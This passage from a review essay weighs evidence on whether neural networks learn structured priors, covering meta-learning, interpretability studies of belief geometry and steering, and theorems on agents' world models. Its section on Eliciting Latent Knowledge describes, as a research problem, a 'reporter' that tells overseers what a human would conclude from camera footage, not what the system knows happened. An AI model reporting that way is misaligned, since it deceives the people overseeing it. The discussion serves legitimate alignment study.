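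McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on a draft of the comment but do not appear to have published a reply. Their main comparison with an ordinary network still holds: changing only the initial weights reduced the number of examples needed about tenfold on frequent strings. But the evidence that those weights contain a Bayesian preference for simplicity is now weak.

### Symbols in the training data

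Griffiths defended explicit structure in the 2010 exchange, partly because people learn quickly and combine ideas freely. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that these abilities no longer show that minds use symbols in ways that networks don't.

Their argument covers three abilities. The first is compositionality, or recombining known parts, so that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Language models now handle requests that combine ideas unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, such as a proof about prime numbers in the style of Shakespeare. The second is productivity, or producing new structures. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence. The third is having inductive biases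 strong enough to learn from a few examples, which networks can acquire through meta-learning.

Networks still make mistakes that a symbolic system wouldn't, such as responding differently to a request because of a spelling error. But people also let what they know about the world interfere with logic, and they struggle with deeply nested sentences. Griffiths and colleagues (2025) think that networks should be compared with actual people, and that by this standard the gap is smaller than ever.

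They still see a role for symbols, since these networks learned from sentences, programs and logical problems, all products of symbolic systems. In Marr's terms, symbols may describe the problem that a mind or network has to solve, while the network describes how it approximates the solution. They thus concede a lot to the connectionists of 2010 but keep part of the opposing view.

The argument depends partly on the disputed experiments, because Griffiths and colleagues cite McCoy and Griffiths' network as evidence that meta-learning can give networks symbolic biases and help them handle longer strings. The failures beyond about 40 As weaken that example, but the evidence from large language models doesn't rely on it.

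Whether such a network has learned structure "unaided" depends on what counts as aid. A transformer has no built-in grammar, but its training text contains grammatical structure. If someone shuffled all the words in that text, no architecture could recover English syntax from it.

Children also learn from sentences produced by people who already have a grammar, so the origin of the data can't by itself distinguish networks from people. Text does include direct help that a toddler lacks, such as textbooks and millions of worked examples, but the difference in the amount of data is more serious.

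### Trillions of words

Large language models train on trillions of words, while estimates for a person learning a language range from 10 million to 100 million. Griffiths and his co-authors acknowledge that language models trained on a human amount of text have much less impressive linguistic abilities.

This is good evidence that a network with random initial weights lacks biases that people have. It doesn't show that those biases are symbolic, or that a network couldn't acquire them. Children also see, touch and act, and evolution shaped their brains before they heard a word. Pretraining differs from evolution as well as from childhood, because it can give a model a knowledge of English, which evolution never gave anyone. So how quickly a finished model learns from examples in its input isn't a fair comparison with how quickly a child learns. McCoy and Griffiths consider ChatGPT a poor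 model of a newborn learner because its training already includes the languages it would have to learn.

A fairer test would give the network a general bias before it sees any real language. In the preprint *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter transformer entirely on artificial sequences. For each sequence, a program drew a new random causal graph of a few dozen hidden variables, simulated how they influenced each other over time, and converted some of them into symbols. The network had to work out each new "language" from the sequence itself. The method extends prior-data fitted networks from tables to text.

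They then gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages without changing its weights. Encoding text with a uniform guess over byte values takes eight bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, the network needed only 0.9 to 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. A million bytes of English is fewer than 200,000 words, far fewer than a child hears. The network also compressed program code, DNA and recorded speech better than two standard compression programs.

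This doesn't close the gap with children, because predicting bytes is much easier than understanding or speaking a language. The network also needed less real text only after training on 150 billion artificial symbols. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose their generator's settings by how well the network transferred to natural language, so their choice added some knowledge of real languages.

The number of symbols may still be a poor measure of how much help such a network gets. A 21-kilobyte program produced all of McCoy and Griffiths' artificial languages, whereas a typical pretraining dataset is hundreds of gigabytes of text. If a short program can replace much of that text, the network needs a lot of practice but little information from its designer. A comparison of data efficiency should therefore count the practice, the designer's program and the real examples separately.

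### An experiment to separate the sources

One experiment could vary all three sources of bias in tasks with a known hidden structure. Each task would have eight species at the tips of a hidden tree, with six ancestors and 13 links. A program gives a property to one ancestor with probability 0.5, then passes its presence or absence along the tree, reversing it with probability 0.1 at each link. The learner is given a table of properties for all eight species, then a new property for four of them, and has to predict that property for the other four. There are only 10,395 possible trees, so a computer can calculate the exact answer by running belief propagation on each.

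The species form a tree in some worlds, a chain in others, and a ring in the rest. Meta-training uses only trees and chains, with tables of up to 20 properties.

1. Take the four architectures that Bencomo and colleagues compared, at similar sizes.
2. Give each of them four kinds of initial weights: random, meta-learned on trees and chains, meta-learned on trees alone, and meta-learned on scrambled tables. To scramble a table, shuffle each property separately among the species. The same number of species still have each property, but relatives no longer resemble each other.
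3. Let each network learn new worlds from tables of 5, 20 and 80 properties, by predicting entries that the researcher has hidden. Measure its distance from the exact answer throughout a long training run, so that the result doesn't depend on when training stops.
4. Repeat the test on rings.
5. Give the same tables to two explicit Bayesian learners. One knows only trees and chains, and the other has Lake and colleagues' general preference for few links. Both may also use the meta-training worlds to estimate how often properties reverse.

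With ten runs of each combination, this would take 160 networks, fewer than Bencomo and colleagues trained. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern.

| Hypothesis | New trees | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture supplies the bias | Some architectures do well even from random weights, and the ranking is similar for all initial weights | The same architectures do best |
| Initial weights encode the training prior | All architectures come close to the exact answer after meta-training on trees and chains | Networks make the same errors as the Bayesian learner that knows only trees and chains |
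| Initial weights hold reusable mechanisms | Meta-training on trees alone helps about as much as trees and chains | The benefit extends to rings |
| Data from the new world are enough | Random weights catch up by 80 properties | Random weights catch up here too |
| Structure has to be built in | All networks stay well behind the Bayesian learners, however long they train | The learner that prefers few links finds the ring, but the networks don't |

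The rings are the clearest test of whether a network has copied the prior or learned reusable mechanisms. Suppose the program goes round the ring, reversing the property with probability 0.1 at each link, and keeps only the draws in which the property returns to its starting value. Neighbours then agree 93% of the time. A learner that treats the ring as a chain has to cut it somewhere, and would expect the two species at the cut to agree only 60% of the time. A network that copied the prior over trees and chains should make this error, but one that learned a general way to compare species should not.

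The Bayesian learners have their forms or preferences built in, and the tables don't contain that knowledge. If these learners outperform the networks with 5 properties but not with 80, built-in structure reduces the data needed but isn't necessary. If the scrambled tables help almost as much as the real ones, meta-training has mainly taught the networks to read tables.

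## What learned structure would mean for interpretability

Even if such an experiment showed that a network had learned the hidden trees, researchers would still want to find them inside it. Interpretability is the study of what networks compute internally. Researchers usually collect activations, look for patterns and then try to work out what they represent. The work on hidden Markov models suggests that researchers could sometimes calculate which pattern to look for before they start. The argument for this optimistic view has four premises.

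1. Training data have hidden structure, such as the state of a process or the topic of a document.
2. A network has to track that structure to predict well.
3. It stores what it tracks in a simple geometric form, such as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for three hidden states.
4. Researchers can therefore calculate the shape in advance, find it in the activations and test it by moving the activations within the shape.

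Few people would dispute the first premise for ordinary text, but nobody has written down the process that produces text, so the shape that process implies can't be calculated. The second premise is a theorem for ideal recurrent networks but only a hypothesis for transformers, and real networks fall short of the ideal. The taxi and chess networks, for example, predicted well without reliably tracking the true state.

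Most of the support for the third and fourth premises comes from the small transformers trained on Mess3 and other synthetic processes. Some evidence also comes from pretrained language models, but mainly on artificial processes or tasks with a known answer. It is much less clear whether these models store beliefs about ordinary text in the same form.

### A search in Gemma

Without a known process, a researcher has no exact beliefs to fit a probe to and has to search for the shape alone. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this in Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable feature of the text. Levinson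 used a published dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma, with 16,384 directions, of which about 68 are active at each token.

He grouped directions that lie near a common low-dimensional subspace. For each group, he used another small network to try to describe the activity as a position inside a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He chose 13 groups that this description fitted well, 11 of them as triangles.

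A triangle can easily be a false positive. Suppose one direction responds to first-person text, another to second-person text and a third to third-person text. Together, these directions could form a triangle even if the network never represents uncertainty between the three kinds of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a position in the triangle predicted the probabilities of 50 possible next tokens better than the best single direction did. He ran the test separately on positions near the corners and positions in the interior, then repeated the procedure on groups of randomly chosen directions. Only three of the random groups fitted a shape well enough to test.

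Five of the 13 real groups passed at least one version of the test, and none of the three random ones did. (A caption in the paper mentions a random group that passed, but the figures don't show one.) With only three controls, this difference could be chance. If random groups passed as often as real ones, all three would still fail about 23% of the time. The paper's tiny p-values don't rule this out, because they compare tokens within a group, not one group with another. Several coordinates can also beat a single direction just because they carry more information, whether or not that information is a belief. Levinson raises this possibility for one of the groups with the strongest results, whose 26 directions may combine several overlapping distinctions.

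Levinson also pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Four of the five successful groups didn't qualify for this test, because the judge couldn't reliably match even unaltered text to their corners. The fifth, which seemed to represent grammatical person, scored 0.42, the highest of any group, while the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. But the fifth group's coordinates had beaten the best single direction only near the corners, whereas a mixture of hypotheses should matter most in the interior. He describes the evidence as preliminary.

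The method also has limited power. Levinson first tried it on a small transformer trained on five independent processes, much like the one Shai and colleagues studied. It recovered all five without prior information about them, but its fit to the true beliefs averaged only R² = 0.61. Mixed results in Gemma are therefore weak evidence against belief geometry as well as for it.

### Uncertainty in production models

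A simpler pattern appeared in the small transformers of the Bayesian wind tunnel experiments. The vectors that attention passes on in the last layer lay along a curve ordered by entropy, from certain predictions to uncertain ones. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who ran those experiments, looked for this curve in Pythia, Llama, Qwen and other open language models in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025).

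The researchers expected prompts on a single subject to show the curve more clearly than prompts on mixed subjects. In Llama 3.2 1B, the two main directions accounted for 51% of the variance on mixed prompts and 74% on mathematics prompts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share rose from 21% to 48%. However, the researchers acknowledge that the narrower vocabulary of mathematics prompts could produce the same effect. Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. For Phi-2 on mixed prompts, the paper gives this share as 61% in one place and 34% in another.

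In a second experiment, the prompt contained up to eight labelled words as evidence, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. In four of the five models tested, position along the main direction correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80 with the entropy of an exact posterior. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information that attention uses, the correlation was 0.03.

One of the controls is hard to interpret. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels within a prompt, the pattern largely disappeared. They expected this because they thought shuffling removed the evidence. But in their formula the posterior depends only on the numbers of positive and negative labels, which shuffling doesn't change, so the exact posterior should have stayed the same.

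Entropy also contains much less information than a belief. A model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 has the same entropy as one that gives it 0.1, so even a direction that tracked entropy perfectly would show only how certain the model was, not which answer it rated more likely.

Agarwal and colleagues removed the entropy direction from five layers of Pythia 410M at once. This reduced the correlation between position along the direction and the entropy of the model's predictions from 0.27 to 0.07. The fit between the model's answers and the Bayesian answers changed by less than 1%, although it should have worsened if the model relied on the direction. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not perform it. The model may also store its uncertainty in other directions, or this direction may be a by-product. In either case, a probe would have found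 a real pattern with little influence on the model's answers.

### Steering along a curve

Interventions have worked better where researchers already knew the shape of a concept. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer, and the seven averages formed a ring in the order of the week. The model's output probabilities also formed a ring, because the model gave most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to the neighbouring days.

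The researchers then steered the model, replacing its activations to change the answer from one day to another. They compared the usual method, which moves in a straight line across the inside of the ring, with moving along a smooth curve fitted to the ring. On the curved path the answer passed through the days in order, while on the straight path it jumped between days that were not adjacent. The table shows how much the outputs differed from those the model normally gives on each task, so lower is better.

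| Concept | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path through the model's normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For days of the week, the activations they found followed the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The method also worked for structure learned from the prompt. When the prompt contained a random walk over words arranged in a 5 × 5 grid, the researchers could change the model's horizontal position without changing its vertical position, and vice versa.

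This is good evidence that the shape of the activations affects the output. But Wurgaft and colleagues already knew the order of the days and the layout of the grid, and the concept they changed was the answer itself. They say more useful control would require changing intermediate quantities, such as an object's shape when the model is estimating its weight. A hidden cause like rain is also an intermediate quantity.

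The straight path's poor score also partly reflects the task. Someone who can't remember whether a meeting is on Monday or Thursday can sensibly split their belief between the two. In Mess3, a belief like this lies on the straight line between two corners. Llama's arithmetic questions have one correct answer, so an even split between distant days counted as abnormal. The right shape therefore depends on both the concept and the kinds of uncertainty the task produces.

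### Networks with a known prior

Prior-data fitted networks fall between toy transformers and language models, because people use them on real tables but their training data come from a program that researchers can inspect. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave seven of these networks points from a wave and looked in the activations for the wave's frequency, which is how quickly its values rise and fall. A network needs something like frequency to decide how much a known point reveals about a nearby unknown one.

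A linear probe recovered the frequency from all seven trained networks with an R² of at least 0.95. The same kind of probe reached only 0.18 on an untrained version of one network. A nonlinear probe reached 0.99 even on the untrained network, so a high R² from a nonlinear probe would not be evidence that a network had learned to represent the frequency.

One of the seven had trained only on data from decision trees, whose values jump between flat steps and contain no waves. The frequency was still linearly readable, with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.09 before training. This supports the hopeful argument in one way, since a useful quantity emerged that nobody had explicitly put into the prior. It also makes the fourth premise harder to apply, because someone who listed the training program's variables would not have found frequency among them.

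To test whether the networks used this information, Sharma and colleagues ran one on two waves and copied part of its internal state from one run to the other. In a network trained on decision trees, copying the 16 of 192 directions most closely related to frequency moved the predictions 68% of the way towards those for the other wave. Copying 16 random directions moved them 6% of the way. The chosen directions probably also carried other information, such as where the peaks fall, because frequency alone isn't enough to predict a wave's values.

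Real tables have no single true frequency, so Sharma and colleagues tested only whether the information from a table passes through a small part of TabPFN 2.5. In seven of eight pairs of real datasets, copying 64 of the 192 directions had 85% to 95% of the effect of copying all of them. This narrows down where to look for the hidden quantities but doesn't identify them. The researchers say they have shown where the frequency information is and that the network uses it, but not how attention constructs it.

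### What an agent's choices reveal

All these methods need access to activations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what researchers could learn from an agent's choices alone. Their agent receives a goal and acts in an environment with a finite number of states, which it can always see. The regret condition requires the agent to do nearly as well as possible on every goal up to a certain complexity:

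P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. A goal's complexity n is the number of steps that must happen in order. A goal can also allow a choice between several sequences.

Those choices reveal the agent's knowledge. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, but the researcher doesn't know this. She gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can step left and succeed if the door then opens at most k times in ten pulls, or step right and succeed if the door then opens more than k times.

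When k is 6, the chance of success is 35% on the left and 65% on the right, so a good agent steps right. When k is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it steps left. The researcher sees the choice change at 7 out of 10 and estimates the probability as 0.7. A much less reliable agent, with δ at 0.5, could make the wrong choice at both values, but it would still have to step right when k is 5 and left when k is 8, so the estimate would fall between 0.6 and 0.8.

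Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete transition model, which contains the probability of each possible next state after each action. Richens and colleagues prove that if p is the true probability of a transition, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.1 when n is 50 and 0.01 when n is 5,000. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that plan only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even when they are perfect.

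They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret condition, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption as long as δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin to decide its first step would succeed half the time, whatever the lever's probability was. Half is always at least 50% of the best possible chance, so the agent could meet the condition with δ at 0.5 and know nothing about the lever. Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully see, and shows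 that the result requires competence on far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

These theorems are about what information a network has, not how it stores it. The procedure would recover the same model from a planner that simulates the lever, a network with thousands of unrelated rules, or a huge table listing the best first step for every goal. Richens and colleagues say their result doesn't show that an agent uses a world model to plan. The procedure recovers the real probabilities to within the stated error, and these may differ from what the agent "believes". To recover the agent's own model, they have to assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model.

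The original theorem also requires the researcher to describe goals using states the agent can see. The method can measure how often the lever opens the door, but it can't reveal an unlisted cause, such as a faulty spring.

### One picture from two networks

An experiment with pictures shows how much two networks can differ internally when their outputs are nearly the same. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take a point's coordinates and output its colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures were nearly identical.

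Each hidden unit also has a value at every point, so the researchers could draw its activity as a picture. In the bred network, many of these pictures showed orderly patterns that matched the skull's symmetry and parts, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the pictures looked like irregular fragments, and changing a weight usually distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to any of its parts.

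Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. The network handles one idea, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unrelated pieces (fractured), and ideas that should be separate share the same pieces (entangled). They hypothesize that ordinary training often produces such representations, including in large models. If so, the third premise would be false even for networks whose outputs are excellent.

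The skulls show conclusively that a network's outputs don't determine its internals, but they are weak evidence about language models. The trained network was trained on only one picture, so representing the mouth as a separate part would have given it no advantage. Shai and colleagues' transformers were trained on many combinations of independent processes and did learn to represent the processes separately. But even with varied data, a network may not learn the arrangement a researcher expects. Tenenbaum and McCoy's ten LSTMs, for example, learned different arrangements from the same data.

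### Variables that people have no words for

A neural network could have a structured internal model whose variables don't match human concepts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, explains this problem with two Bayesian networks. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan of action. The system's knowledge of the vault is one Bayesian network, with many hidden variables between the actions and the video. A person watching the video uses a smaller one, with a variable for whether the diamond is still there.

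Now suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system's network distinguishes this from a safe diamond, but the person watching the video wrongly infers that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center asked how to train a "reporter", an extra part that reads the system's internal state and answers questions about it.

Two quite different reporters would do equally well on the obvious training data, which is cases where people know the answer. One translates the system's variables into the person's and reports the theft. The other predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that the diamond is safe. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and the training data contains no correct labels for those cases.

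A linear probe fitted to human labels is a simple reporter and has the same weakness. A probe trained to detect whether the diamond is safe may instead detect whether a person would think it is safe.

Translation also assumes that the network contains a structured model to translate. Suppose a network trains on garden records that list only whether the grass and the street are wet. It can predict the street as well as possible from two numbers, a 47% chance that the street is wet when the grass is wet and a 12% chance when the grass is dry. The probability of rain is 46% when the grass is wet and 2% when it's dry, so a linear probe could recover it exactly. But the probe would only be reading whether the grass is wet. If a neighbour had wet the grass with a hose, the probe would still give 46%, while a model that accounted for the hose would give 20%.

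With richer records, a network might distinguish heavy rain, drizzle and fog without having a single quantity for rain, or it might combine rain with other things that make streets wet. Its predictions could then be better than a person's even though no part of it corresponded neatly to the word "rain".

This makes the second premise narrower than it first appears. To predict well, a network must keep the distinctions that affect what it will see next. The categories people use to name hidden causes may match those distinctions, but the training objective doesn't require them to. The problem is smaller for processes like Mess3, because researchers already know the hidden states and only have to check whether the network represents them.

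### An explicit model and a decoded one

Some researchers hope to extract an inspectable model from a trained network, like the one people have from the start when the structure is built in. The table compares an explicit model of the garden with one decoded from a network.

| Question | Explicit model | Decoded model |
|---|---|---|
| What are the variables? | The designer lists them | The researcher has to find them and may miss some |
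| Do the predictions depend on them? | Yes, by construction | Only an intervention on the network can tell |
| Is the inference correct? | Anyone can compare it with Bayes' rule | Testable where someone can calculate the exact answer |
| What if one assumption changes? | Change a number or an arrow and recalculate | An edit to the network may also disturb other information |
| Does the model account for every prediction? | Yes | The researcher has to measure what it leaves out |

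An explicit model can still leave out a cause, such as the neighbour's hose, but a critic could see that it was missing. When a variable is missing from a model decoded from a network, the network may not represent it, or the search may have missed it.

In one rare case, Sharma and colleagues could measure these differences. They trained a decoder to turn a fitted network's internal state into a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two points should be related given the distance between them. A standard statistical method can then use the kernel to make predictions without the network. Anyone can read the formula, reuse it on other data and check the calculation.

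On one family of smooth functions, the kernel's mean squared error was 0.0011, close to the network's 0.00097. On functions built around a single band of frequencies, it was 0.0013, nearly three times the network's 0.00046. The network was therefore using information that the formula left out. The decoder can also produce only kernels that stay the same across the range of inputs, so it would not capture how a function becomes more variable from left to right.

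A decoder of the same design did equally well when the researchers trained it directly on the data, although two of its three training runs failed. A good decoded kernel therefore does not show that the network had already worked the kernel out. The decoder failed on an untrained network's activations, which suggests that training had put the information in a usable form, but the decoder may still have worked out part of the kernel itself.
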